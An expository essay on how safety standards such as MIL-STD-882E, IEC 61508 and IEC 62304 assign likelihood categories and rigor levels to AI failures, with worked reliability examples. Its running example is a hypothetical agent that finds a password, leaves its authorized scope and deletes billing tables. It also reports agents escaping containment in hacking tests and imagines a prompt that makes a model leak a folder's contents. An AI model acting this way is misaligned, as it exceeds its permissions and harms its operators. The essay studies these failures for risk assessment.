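# Assigning Likelihood Categories to New Kinds of AI Failure

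## What a likelihood category assumes

Safety engineers look for ways a system can injure people or destroy property, and they reduce the danger to a level that someone in authority will accept. They can seldom remove every danger, so they rank dangers by how bad the harm would be and how often to expect it. To rate how often, they often choose a likelihood category, which is one of a few ordered classes of expected frequency with names such as "frequent", "remote" or "improbable".

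Likelihood categories work best when someone has counted past failures. Engineers know roughly how often a pump breaks because many similar pumps have run for a long time. A novel failure mode is one whose frequency nobody can compute from past occurrences. Some AI failures are novel in this sense, either because nobody has seen them or because nobody knows how much use produced the few known cases. It is not obvious that such a failure belongs in any likelihood category, or what the category would mean if an engineer assigned one.

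### Hazards, mishaps and the probability levels

A valve might hold back a toxic gas in a building where people work. The pressurized gas is a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm. The valve can stick shut, leak, or open without a command. Each is a failure mode, a specific way a system can fail to do what its users require. If the valve opens on its own and the gas reaches a worker, the result is a mishap. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a military standard that engineers usually call MIL-STD-882E, defines a mishap as an event that unintentionally causes death, injury or damage. The standard has received one amendment, dated 27 September 2023, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the amended version as current.

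Under the standard, risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. Severity has four classes. A catastrophic mishap can kill someone or cost $10 million or more, and a critical one can cause permanent partial disability or cost between $1 million and $10 million. Marginal and negligible mishaps cause less harm or loss. Probability has six levels, A to F, each described both for a single item and for a fleet. An appendix adds example numbers.

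| Level | Single item | Fleet or inventory | Example probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, frequent | Likely to occur often in its life | Occurs continuously | 1 in 10 or more |
| B, probable | Will occur several times in its life | Will occur frequently | From 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 |
| C, occasional | Likely to occur sometime in its life | Will occur several times | From 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 |
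| D, remote | Unlikely, but possible in its life | Unlikely, but one can reasonably expect it | From 1 in 1 million to under 1 in 1,000 |
| E, improbable | So unlikely that one may assume it will not occur in its life | Unlikely, but possible | Under 1 in 1 million |
| F, eliminated | Cannot occur | Cannot occur | None |

Level F is for hazards that designers have removed altogether, and training or warnings cannot move a mishap there. For the other levels, engineers look up severity and probability in a matrix that gives a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. The risk from a catastrophic mishap is high if its probability is "occasional", serious if it is "remote" and medium if it is "improbable". This matters because a representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

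The numerical bounds have less authority than their precision suggests. Early editions of the standard had no numbers. An edition of 1993 introduced them as examples, and McAllister and Turner, in *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, a presentation by an Air Force and a Raytheon engineer, gave their origin as "Done by committee". The committee had too few levels to move down one factor of ten at a time, so it jumped from one in a thousand to one in a million, a figure that came from munitions work and seemed unapproachably small. That is why "remote" spans a factor of a thousand while "probable" and "occasional" each span a factor of ten. In the 2012 edition, as Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, pointed out, the mandatory section became purely verbal and the numbers moved to the appendix. (One survives in the mandatory text as a gloss: "improbable" generally means less than one in a million.)

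When a program does use numbers, the Department of Defense defines frequency as the actual or expected number of mishaps divided by a specified exposure. Exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts failures, such as the life of one item, flight hours, miles driven, missile firings or years of service. The same hazard can fall into different categories depending on which of these the engineer chooses. According to a footnote to the appendix, the program should also define the size of its fleet.

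### A valve that fits the method

Suppose that a company has run 1,000 identical gas valves for 10,000 hours each, or 10 million operating hours in all, and that two of them opened without a command. The failure rate, the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, is then

2 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0000002 per hour, or 2 in 10 million.

The company now installs another valve of the same make, which it will replace after 10,000 hours. The expected number of failures in that valve's life is

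0.0000002 × 10,000 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

An expected count of 0.002 is practically the same as the probability of at least one failure. If every such opening leads to a mishap, the mishap probability is also 0.002, which falls between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, so the category is C, "occasional". If people are in the room only a tenth of the time, the probability that someone is there to breathe the gas falls to 0.0002 and the category to "remote", even though the part's failure rate is the same. The standard's categories apply to mishaps, and a failure mode's rate is only an input to choosing one.

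Even here, the words and the numbers do not match perfectly. An engineer who had only the verbal description for a single item would hardly call a 1-in-500 event "likely to occur sometime". The better match is "unlikely, but possible", which is the description for "remote". With a catastrophic severity, choosing the words over the numbers would lower the risk from high to serious. The fleet description fits better. Across 1,000 new valves the company should expect about two failures, which is at least close to "will occur several times". But the chance of at least one failure in that fleet is about 86 percent, and anyone who compared that figure with the numerical bounds would have to write "frequent". McAllister and Turner noted that the previous edition applied the numbers to an individual item, and that the edition before it did not specify what they applied to.

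Two failures are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. A standard 90 percent confidence interval for a count of two is about 0.4 to 6.3, so the lifetime figure could plausibly be between 0.0004 and 0.006, and the bottom of that range falls in the "remote" category. The method still succeeds, because it gives a category, a margin of error and a way for someone else to check both.

### What the valve example needed

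The calculation was short because four things were already in place.

A likelihood category assumes a defined failure event. For a valve, somebody has to decide, for example, that an uncommanded opening counts and a slow leak does not. Ma (2023), in *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, compiled the history of 7,907 motor-operated valves in US nuclear power plants from 1998 through 2022 and sorted their failures into three modes: failure to open or close, failure to operate or control, and spurious operation, which means opening or closing without a command. Since 2016, this series of studies has counted only "hard" failures, in which the valve would certainly have failed during a 24-hour mission. Earlier editions also counted degraded valves that would probably have failed, so the same valves produce a different failure count under each rule.

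A likelihood category requires a count of exposure, and Ma's record has one for each failure mode, in a unit that suits it. Valves that operate 20 times a year or less failed to open or close 686 times in 958,420 demands, or about 1 in 1,400. Exposure to spurious operation is measured in time, and an industry-wide estimate from 2020 gives a mean rate of 2.54 per 100 million hours for the same group of valves. Over a life of 10,000 hours, that rate gives a probability of about 0.00025, which is in the "remote" category.

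A count of events can mislead badly without a denominator, such as miles driven. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, studied 479 times that self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode during tests on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Because the companies had recorded their mileage, they could also be ranked by events per mile, and that ranking differed from the ranking by raw count.

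Treating 1,000 valves used for 10,000 hours each as 10 million hours of one kind of thing makes sense only if every hour carries the same risk, whichever valve it belongs to and whenever it falls. Valves meet this condition only approximately. In Ma's data, the low-demand group failed to open or close 45 times in 41,062 demands in 1998 and 7 times in 36,427 demands in 2022, and the decline over the last ten years is far too steady to be chance. The average rate over the whole period is nearly four times the 2022 rate. Judged per demand against the appendix's bounds, these valves went from "occasional" to "remote" in 24 years. A drift this slow is easily handled by giving recent years more weight.

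Finally, it needed past observations of the item or of similar items. The new valve has no history of its own, so its likelihood category relies on the records of the thousand valves before it. Deciding which items are similar enough to include takes judgment. Ma pooled valves from 16 plant systems but kept those that operate more than 20 times a year separate.

The arithmetic of the borrowing is worth a look, because it shows what happens when the record runs dry. To estimate the hourly rate for a single year with *f* failures in *T* hours, Ma used

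(*f* + 0.5) ÷ (0.5/*μ* + *T*),

where *μ* is the rate pooled over all the years of the comparison. A year with no failures still gets a rate above zero, which is sensible, since the other years show that such failures happen. The pooled rate *μ* has the same half-failure in its own numerator: it is the total number of failures plus 0.5, divided by the total hours. If no valve had ever failed in that way, the formula would still return a number, but the number would come entirely from the exposure and the 0.5 that statisticians add by convention.

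### Trained models, versions and capabilities

A trained model is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights using data until the program's outputs are close to what the developer wanted. Nobody writes out the rules the program follows. The language models behind chatbots are trained models.

A company that deploys a model gives it instructions (the prompt), connects it to software tools such as a web browser or a database, and filters its inputs and outputs. A model version is one fixed set of trained weights together with the prompts, tools and filters around it. Changing the weights or adding a tool makes a new version.

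A capability is something that a model version can do under at least some conditions, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. Pan and colleagues stress that capability differs from reliability. They argue that average accuracy on a test set measures what a system can do, but not how dependably it will do it, or refrain from doing it, over months of use. Capabilities also matter directly to hazards, because a model that cannot write working attack code cannot cause a mishap by writing it.

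Every assumption in the valve example is harder to satisfy for models of this kind. Engineers have no agreed definition of failure for them, so two people reading the same log can count different numbers of failures. Operators who report failures rarely record how much the model was used, and without that nobody can turn the counts into rates. The developer can change the weights, the prompt or the tools at any time, and evidence about the previous version may then no longer apply. A new version may also have a capability that no earlier version had, and the record of earlier versions cannot contain failures that depend on that capability.

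### An agent outside its scope

An AI agent is a model version that carries out a task in a series of steps, using tools to act on other systems. Suppose a company sets one up to delete old log files in a single project's storage area and authorizes it to act only there. Partway through, the agent comes across a password in a configuration file, uses it to enter the company's billing database, and deletes several tables to free up space.

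The hazard is a usable password within reach of a system that can act on it. The failure mode is that the agent takes an action outside the scope that its operator authorized. The mishap is the loss of the billing records, and an engineer can grade its severity without any history at all, by asking what it would cost to do without them. If the answer is $3 million, the mishap is critical. The likelihood is much harder. (The standard does have a separate procedure for software, which starts from how much control the software has rather than from a frequency.)

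Agents have already failed in roughly this way. Pan and colleagues list "unauthorized action and scope violation" among the failures of agentic conduct, and they cite tests of hacking ability in which agents got past their containment and affected real systems while the usual safeguards were weakened or off. They use such accounts to classify causes but decline to derive rates from them, because the accounts don't record exposure, meaning how often agents could have failed in this way. Without that, no one can calculate a frequency, so the out-of-scope action counts as a novel failure mode even though people have seen it happen.

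The company can fix part of this problem. It can list the tools and targets the agent may use, much as Pan and colleagues recommend, so that a program can count any action outside the list. It still has to decide whether the failure occurs when the agent reads the password, tries it, or gets into the database. It can also log tasks, tool calls or hours as exposure, but the log starts at zero on the day of deployment and covers only one version of the model. If the company replaces the model three months later, someone has to judge whether those three months of data also describe the new version.

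In the risk matrix, a critical mishap is a "high" risk if its likelihood is frequent or probable, "serious" if occasional, and "medium" if remote or improbable. The choice of category therefore determines whether the users' representative has to agree to the deployment. When rate data are missing, the Department of Defense tells engineers to rely on the verbal descriptions of the categories. Someone at the company must then choose between "likely to occur sometime" and "unlikely, but possible" for an agent that has not yet run.

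## Whether a systematic fault can have a failure rate

Some safety engineers would choose neither description for the log-cleaning agent. They would call its tendency to leave its scope a design fault, and they think a design fault has no frequency for a category to describe. Their view depends on a distinction between parts that break and designs that are wrong.

### Random hardware failures and systematic faults

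The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures in IEC 61508, its standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because the hardware has degraded, as when a seal corrodes. A systematic failure follows deterministically from some cause, according to *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary. Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar can eliminate it.

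A failure is an event, and a fault is the flaw behind it. A systematic fault is a flaw in design, code, data or training that produces a failure whenever its triggering conditions occur. If a designer chose a valve lubricant that thickens in freezing weather, every valve of that make will stick on every freezing day, and replacing one with a new copy won't help. *Random Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, includes a note from an international technical report stating that a systematic failure has a probability of 1 once the conditions are met.

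Engineers routinely assign rates to random failures. *Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, describes the rate as constant during a component's useful life and as changing while the component is new or wearing out. According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, by the consultancy exida, the standards committee left systematic failures out of the failure-rate calculation because a change could fix them permanently.

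The boundary between systematic and random failures is not always clear. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Morgan (2018) objected that the IEC's definition of random hardware failure looks incomplete. Morgan's example was stray photons that flip a bit in a computer's memory, where the timing is surely random but nothing has worn out. AI systems also have bit flips, since they run on ordinary chips. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers already measure bit-flip rates on such hardware and have linked them to losses in a model's accuracy. Nobody disputes that these failures have a rate, so the dispute is over whether failures caused by the software and the weights have one.

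### The argument that software has no rate

Take a program whose code and configuration stay the same, running on hardware that works. The argument then has four steps.

1. Given the same input and the same internal state, the program always produces the same output.
2. Nothing in the program wears out, so it cannot start to fail on an input that it handled correctly yesterday in the same state.
3. The input and the state therefore settle whether the program fails, and its failures are not random.
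4. A failure rate describes random events, so the program has no failure rate.

Some standards accept this conclusion and ask developers for rigorous work in place of a number.

The two premises are true of most ordinary software if "state" is defined broadly enough to cover everything that can affect the result. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, a paper from City University in London, points out that software failures are often hard to reproduce because they depend on things like the activity of other programs on the same computer. An engineer who reruns the same input and gets a different result has usually missed some part of the state, but to the engineer the failure looks as irregular as the breakdown of a mechanical part.

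The weak step is the inference that a deterministic program's failures are not random. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out the standard reply, drawn from the software reliability literature and in particular from Littlewood and Strigini's *Software Reliability and Dependability*. The program is fixed, but an assessor does not know which inputs and conditions trigger its faults or which inputs will arrive. More study could reduce the first uncertainty, but the second is a matter of chance in the ordinary sense, because it depends on what users, machines and the weather do next. A failure happens when an input arrives that triggers a fault, so an assessor needs probabilities even though the program contains nothing random.

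### Putting the inputs into the sum

The reply needs a description of use. An operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that a system meets in operation. The probability of failure on demand is then the chance that the next request, drawn from that profile, produces a failure. (In IEC 61508 the term covers only dangerous failures of a safety function, and Zhao's formula follows that usage.) For a deterministic program it is

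PFD = sum over all inputs *x* of *F*(*x*) × *P*(*x*),

where *F*(*x*) is 1 if the program fails on input *x* and 0 if it does not, and *P*(*x*) is the probability of that input.

Suppose a small program receives a pressure reading and decides whether to keep a gas valve shut. The programmer forgot that a loose sensor cable sends a blank reading. The program treats a blank reading as zero pressure and opens the valve. Two plants run identical copies of the program, and the second plant has old cables.

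| Reading | Failure, *F* | Probability at the first plant | Probability at the second plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0.9895 | 0.97 |
| High | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Blank | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |

At the first plant the sum is 0 × 0.9895 + 0 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.0005 = 0.0005. At the second it is 0.02, or 40 times as high. If each controller takes 2,000 readings a year, the first plant should expect one failure a year and the second 40. Those are failure rates in the full sense, with a unit of exposure, and they come from a fault that is entirely systematic. (A loose cable would really send blanks until somebody fixed it, so the failures would come in runs. The yearly average would be the same.)

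The "no rate" argument is right on two points, but they do not show that nobody can give a rate for this program in this plant. The program alone has no rate, because a third plant with soldered cables would have zero probability of failure with the same flaw in the same code. Correcting one line also removes these failures at every plant for good, which no repair to a worn seal can do.

Estimating the rate without knowing which inputs fail takes more assumptions. Zhao's assumptions for the simple case are that the tests come from the same profile as real use, each test is an independent draw, the configuration stays fixed and resets between demands, and the results are judged accurately. If these hold, the demands form a Bernoulli process, like a series of draws from an urn of good and bad balls, and the share of failures in the tests estimates the probability of failure on demand. *Software,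 the Urn Model, and Failure* traces this approach back more than forty years and credits it with success in assessing the protection software of British nuclear power plants.

Part 7 of IEC 61508 has an annex that introduces the method, which is a little odd given the practice of leaving systematic failures out of the calculation. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, called the annex's guidance sparse and sometimes misleading. Critics of the method include Daniels and Tudor, who offered examples in 2022 to show that treating software in this way is flawed. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answered that their examples break the conditions that anyone must meet before modelling any process like this, including hardware. That reply defends the mathematics well enough, but it leaves open how often real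 software meets the conditions, which is what matters for AI.

### Why a count of bugs is not a rate

If a fault's contribution depends on how often its trigger occurs, two faults that look alike in a bug list can differ greatly in importance. In 1984, Adams, an IBM researcher, studied nine of the company's large software products and found that about a third of the faults users had encountered each appeared, on average, only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Such faults get noticed only because many customers run the same product. With 5,000 installations in constant use, such a fault would appear about once a year.

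Zhao calculates that removing 100 faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 100 ÷ 5,000 = 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of fixing defects in advance comes from a fairly small number that cause failures often and turn up early in a product's life, and that a typical user did better to leave most other defects alone until they caused trouble.

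A long list of known faults therefore does not show whether failures are frequent or rare. The same is true of AI, where much testing consists of people trying to make a model fail. Zhao calls this debug testing and contrasts it with acceptance testing, which samples the ways people would use the system. He places benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) that are meant to challenge a model nearer to debug testing, because their often difficult tasks expose weaknesses rather than reproduce any particular user's work. Other benchmarks aim to cover a representative range of tasks, but Zhao cautions that coverage alone does not show that a benchmark matches actual use.

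Failures from deliberately hard tests can still be used if the tester knows how much the test differed from real use. Suppose blank readings make up half of a test set for the valve program and 0.0005 of real readings at the first plant. Each failure on a blank reading should then count as 0.0005 ÷ 0.5 = 0.001 of a failure. Zhao warns that this reweighting cannot correct for kinds of input the test left out.

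### What changes with learned models

A language model's faults are systematic by the IEC's definition. The weights of a model version do not wear out, and a bad habit from training stays until the developer changes the weights, the prompt, the tools or the filters. The reply from software reliability theory ought to apply, and Zhao argues that its concepts do. The assumptions get harder to satisfy, though, as his comparison of five estimation problems brings out. A shortened version:

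| System | One trial | How anyone knows it failed | What can link one trial to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | One toss | By looking | Nothing, if the mechanism is stable |
| Safety software in a plant | One demand on the safety function | Specification, plant state, logs | Incomplete reset between demands |
| Image classifier | One prediction | Reference labels, sometimes wrong | Duplicate images, images from one source |
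| Self-driving car | One trip or scenario, or a distance | Telemetry, reconstruction, expert review | Shared routes, weather, software versions |
| Language model service | One task, perhaps over many turns | Rules, human or model judges who may disagree | Shared users, conversation history, memory, retrieved documents |

Random sampling is the most obvious difference. A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks a fragment at random, using those probabilities. The same prompt can then fail on one run and succeed on the next, so the first premise of the "no rate" argument is false for such a system. The sum still works if *F*(*x*), which is 0 or 1, is replaced with the share of runs that fail on input *x*.

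Say that the log-cleaning agent receives three kinds of request. Ninety percent ask it to delete logs older than 30 days, and it never leaves its scope on those. Nine percent ask it to free up a stated amount of space, and it leaves its scope once in 100 runs. The last one percent ask it to free up as much space as it can, and there it strays 3 times in 10. The probability of failure on demand is

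0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.0039,

or about 1 in 256, and roughly three quarters of it comes from the rarest request. A small error in the estimated share of that request would move the total more than a good deal of extra testing on the common one.

These three "inputs" are kinds of request, and people word a request in many ways. Zhao notes that a calculator that ignores spaces treats "17+25" and "17 + 25" as the same sum, whereas a language model may answer one wording of a request acceptably and an equivalent wording wrongly. He cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changes of prompt format that kept the meaning moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model from Meta, by as much as 76 percentage points. This worst-case figure does not show how often users use the bad formats. An assessor would need to add a distribution over the wordings of each request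 to the profile, after checking that the profile did not already account for them.

The agent's 0.3 could also mean different things depending on whether the user's wording matters. The agent might stray three times in ten however the user phrases the request, or it might stray every time on a phrasing that three users in ten prefer and never on the others. Both give the same overall rate, but in the second case users who prefer the bad phrasing meet the failure on every such request, and no user meets it three times in ten.

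An average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures will happen together. A corroded seal in one valve usually doesn't affect the valve in the next building, but every copy of a model version has the same weights, so every user who sends the triggering input is exposed to the same fault. Suppose a million people each send one request a day, and the chance of failure averages 1 in 1,000. If failures were independent, about 1,000 people would experience one each day, and the number would nearly always fall between 900 and 1,100. But suppose the model fails only on a single topic, and fails every time. If nobody asks about that topic for 999 days and everybody asks about it on the next, perhaps because of the news, the average is still 1,000 failures a day, but all million happen on one day. A likelihood category based on the average would be the same in both cases.

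When outcomes are linked, Zhao notes, 2,000 responses can provide much less information than 2,000 independent trials. In the extreme case, where each conversation of 20 responses goes either wholly right or wholly wrong, 2,000 responses amount to 100 observations. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model of this clustering in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*. In their model, a session moves between hidden conditions, each with its own chance of success, and the condition during one task affects the condition during the next. Their experiments with OpenAI and Anthropic models suggested that ignoring this dependence can make reliability estimates overconfident. They assembled the sessions from benchmark questions, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown.

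### One model, three mixes of work

Reliability estimates for real language models depend on how the models are used. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's reliability as the probability that it completes a stated number of future tasks without failure, when the tasks come from a given operational profile. Its method, HIP-LLM, combines test results from narrow areas, weighting them by how often each kind of task occurs, and reports a range to reflect uncertainty about the assessor's prior beliefs.

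Two of their tests measured reading. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H asks multiple-choice questions at high-school level. OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, got 90.9 percent on BoolQ and 55.2 percent on RACE-H. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90.0 and 84.0 percent. The researchers then estimated how reliably each model would read under three mixes of work, with RACE-H questions making up 10, 51.7 or 90 percent. Weighted averages of the scores come close enough to these estimates to show the pattern.

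| Share of RACE-H in the work | GPT-4o, expected failures | Claude Sonnet 4.5, expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 51.7% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

GPT-4o's inferred reliability fell steeply as the share of harder questions grew, and the ranges for the three mixes were well separated. Sonnet 4.5's ranges largely overlapped. The mix of work therefore changes the estimate for GPT-4o by more than a factor of three, while an assessor could get the mix badly wrong for Sonnet 4.5 and still be roughly right. It seems useful to find out how much the mix matters for a model before arguing over its category. If the failure probability is about equal across every kind of task anyone can think of, not knowing the profile matters little.

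The researchers did not measure the mixes. They took the middle one from the sizes of the two test sets and chose the others to show the effect. In describing their plotted results, they also place GPT-4o above two smaller models on RACE-H, but their own table of scores ranks it last there, so the example is better evidence for the mechanism than for how well GPT-4o reads. The method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session with no memory of the last, so it does not cover agents like the log cleaner. Zhao suggests that for an agent the unit may have to be a complete run with a defined end, and the judge has to look at intermediate actions as well as the final answer, since an agent can finish its task correctly and delete a billing table on the way.

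### A prompt that nobody may ever type

The reply from software reliability theory is weakest when only one exact input triggers the failure. Suppose a tester finds a 40-word prompt that always makes a model version send the contents of its working folder to a public website, and no other prompt does. Every term in the sum except one is then zero, and the probability of failure on demand equals the probability that a user types those 40 words.

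Suppose a tester finds a 40-word prompt that always makes a model reveal a folder's contents. The failure rate then depends on how often people enter that prompt, and almost nothing is known about that. Adams could estimate rates even for faults that caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use, because customers had run into them, but this prompt has no record of use. Counting the possible 40-word texts would give a tiny probability that is valid only if people choose their words at random, and in fact they copy prompts from one another. If the tester publishes the prompt, curious users will try it within hours. Someone who wants the folder's contents will enter it deliberately, and there is no stable usage profile for people who choose inputs to cause failures.

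The fault may also cover more than one prompt. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues recall an older finding that the inputs that cause failures in conventional software may form connected regions. A tester who has found one failing prompt has probably found part of such a region, and should try similar wordings before describing the fault as limited to that prompt.

The military standard's category "improbable" may well fit this fault, but assigning it would be a forecast about what people will type, which no amount of testing the model could confirm. "Eliminated" would be wrong, because the hazard remains even if nobody ever triggers it. The developer can block that exact text with an input filter, which sets the one known term in the sum to zero but does nothing about the neighboring prompts that nobody has tried.

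## Standards that replace likelihood with required rigor

A developer who cannot say how often a fault will cause a failure can often still say how bad the failure would be and what might stop it from doing harm. Under several software safety standards, engineers use those two judgments to determine how much checking the software needs before anyone relies on it, without having to forecast what users will type. These standards were designed for programs that people write line by line, though, and some of the checks make little sense for a trained model.

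### Control in place of probability

MIL-STD-882E, the military standard with the six probability levels, has a separate procedure for software. The Department of Defense explains that estimating how likely one software function is to fail is "difficult at best and cannot be based on historical data". Developers usually write software for one application, so engineers have no failure data from similar items to use.

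The engineer first assigns each software function a software control category based on how much authority the function has and what could intervene if it went wrong.

| Control category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls potentially hazardous equipment, and nothing can detect an error and step in before a mishap |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or displays information on which an operator must act at once |
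| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant independent protection against each hazardous condition |
| 4, influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator need not act on it to avoid a mishap |
| 5, no safety impact | None of these |

The engineer then combines the control category with the severity of the worst mishap the function could cause to get the software criticality index, a number from 1 to 5.

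| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2, semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3, redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5, no safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, meaning how deeply the program must analyze and test the function. At index 4, the team only has to run safety-specific tests. At index 3, the tests must be in-depth, and the team must also analyze the requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code. The Department of Defense warns against reading the grid as a risk matrix, although it looks like one. A function with an index of 1 may be acceptable once the team has done the required analysis and testing.

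The last step of the procedure uses risk levels again. If the team skips its tasks or leaves them unfinished, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 and low for index 4. The program manager then either pays for the work or asks someone with the authority to accept the risk.

If the team does finish the rigor tasks, it uses what it found to judge the remaining risk. An appendix gives example criteria based on the number of barriers between a defect and a mishap. A defect that can lead directly to a catastrophic or critical mishap is a high risk. The risk is serious if one independent interlock (a device or check that blocks a dangerous action unless some condition holds) or human action stands in the way, medium if two do, and low if three do. The Department of Defense expects the rigor tasks to make software-caused mishaps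 less likely, but it doesn't estimate by how much.

### The log-cleaning agent's index

The agent in the earlier example found a password, entered the billing database and deleted tables at a cost of $3 million, which is a critical mishap. Nothing could have stopped the deletion, so the agent's control category is autonomous and its criticality index is 1. (The category definitions cover hardware systems, subsystems and components, so applying them to a database stretches them a little.)

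The company can reduce the required rigor by changing the arrangement around the agent. If it holds every deletion for an hour while an independent monitor cancels any outside the authorized area, the agent is semi-autonomous and the index is 2. If a person must also confirm each deletion, backed up by redundant protections such as a separate permission check, the category is redundant fault tolerant and the index is 3. Nobody estimates how often the agent strays, so the awkward choice between "occasional" and "remote" doesn't come up.

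The engineer does need to know how far the agent can reach. Its assigned job is to delete old logs in one project, and doing that badly might cost less than $100,000 at worst. Someone who graded only the assigned job would call the severity negligible and arrive at index 4, which requires no analysis beyond testing. They would arrive at index 1 only if somebody had thought of the stray password in advance. A valve controller's wiring determines what its software can move, whereas an agent's control category depends on whatever credentials it can reach and can change in the middle of a task. The method carries over to agents reasonably well if the company restricts an agent's access before classifying it.

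### Assuming that the software fails

Under the 2006 edition of IEC 62304, a software life cycle standard for medical devices, makers had to assume a 100 percent probability for any software malfunction that could cause a hazard. The edition's reason, quoted by the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, was that there was no agreement on how to determine the probability of software failures with traditional statistics. Weapons engineers have a similar convention. Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, quotes a Defense Department handbook under which software errors get the value 1 unless some analysis supports a lower one.

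Read literally, the medical rule meant that the risk of standalone software was rarely acceptable. With no hardware to catch mistakes, an assumed failure probability of 100 percent makes the probability of harm too high. Georg Heidenreich, who followed the discussions in the joint ISO and IEC working group, has said that the assumption was only ever meant for safety classification. The 2015 amendment added that limit to the text. A maker still assumes a 100 percent probability of failure when choosing the software's safety class, which determines how much of the standard's process applies. Only protective measures outside the software can lower the class. When estimating risk, the maker may now use a more realistic figure.

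The Johner Institute adds that a single test with the right output disproves the 100 percent figure. That is true if the figure means 100 percent per use, but the rule gives no unit of exposure. It could also mean that the failure will happen at least once somewhere over the life of a widely used device, which is a sensible assumption when deciding how carefully to build it.

### Ranking failures by what comes after them

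If every software failure has probability 1, it may seem that nobody can rank failure modes by likelihood any more. The usual reply relies on how device makers calculate harm. ISO 14971, their risk management standard, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In practice makers often split the probability of harm in two:

probability of harm = *P*1 × *P*2,

where *P*1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, meaning that a patient is exposed to a hazard, and *P*2 is the probability that the situation then leads to harm. Only *P*1 contains the software failure.

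This example uses a program that shows a nurse which drug to give and how much. The figures are invented, and the harm in each row is a serious injury.

| Software failure, assumed to happen | *P*1 | *P*2 | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out an allergy warning; nobody else checks | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Shows the wrong drug; the nurse catches 95 percent of these errors | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
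| Shows a dose 10 percent too high; nobody notices | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The first and last failures both have a *P*1 of 1, but one is 40 times as bad as the other because of *P*2 alone. A maker with time to add only one safeguard would start with the allergy warning.

The reply is only partly right. Suppose the program leaves out the warning once in a million uses and shows the high dose once in a hundred. The probabilities of harm per use are then 0.00000002 and 0.000005, so the high dose is 250 times as dangerous as the missing warning. The table ranks failures by how likely they are to harm the patient once they happen. That ranking helps in deciding where to put a safeguard, but it can be badly wrong about which failure will hurt more people.

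Smith reached a similar ranking for weapons with fault trees, which diagram the combinations of events that lead to an accident. He assumed that a hardware safeguard fails once in 10,000 times and an operator once in 1,000. He set the software's failure probability to 1, so the accident was certain if the software acted alone. Its probability was 1 in 1,000 if an operator also had to fail, 1 in 100 million if two hardware safeguards had to fail, and 1 in a trillion if three did. The differences come entirely from the operator and hardware safeguards, and from Smith's assumption that they fail independently.

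One of Smith's results is a good reason to keep the software's failure probability at 1. In a larger tree for a fictitious missile launcher, that value gave a probability of accidental launch of about 1 in a million. When he lowered the value to 0.1, the result fell by a factor of more than 200,000, to about 4 in a trillion. A drop that large is possible only if the tree multiplies several software failures together as if they were independent. In a real program one fault can cause many of them, and in an AI system they may all come from a single model. Setting the value to 1 avoids this error because multiplying by 1 doesn't lower the result, however many times it is done.

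The Johner Institute suggests an alternative to using a failure probability of 1 in risk estimates. If a maker follows the development rules and tests with code coverage close to 100 percent, it should be able to assume at most one failure in 100 per use case, even for new software. The institute notes that a probability class usually spans a factor of 100, so a rough figure is enough. This is a rule of thumb, and its main condition, high code coverage, means little for a neural network. Code coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. Nearly every input to a neural network runs the same statements with different numbers, so one test can reach almost full coverage, but the maker learns nothing from it about the next input.

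### Machine learning in medical devices

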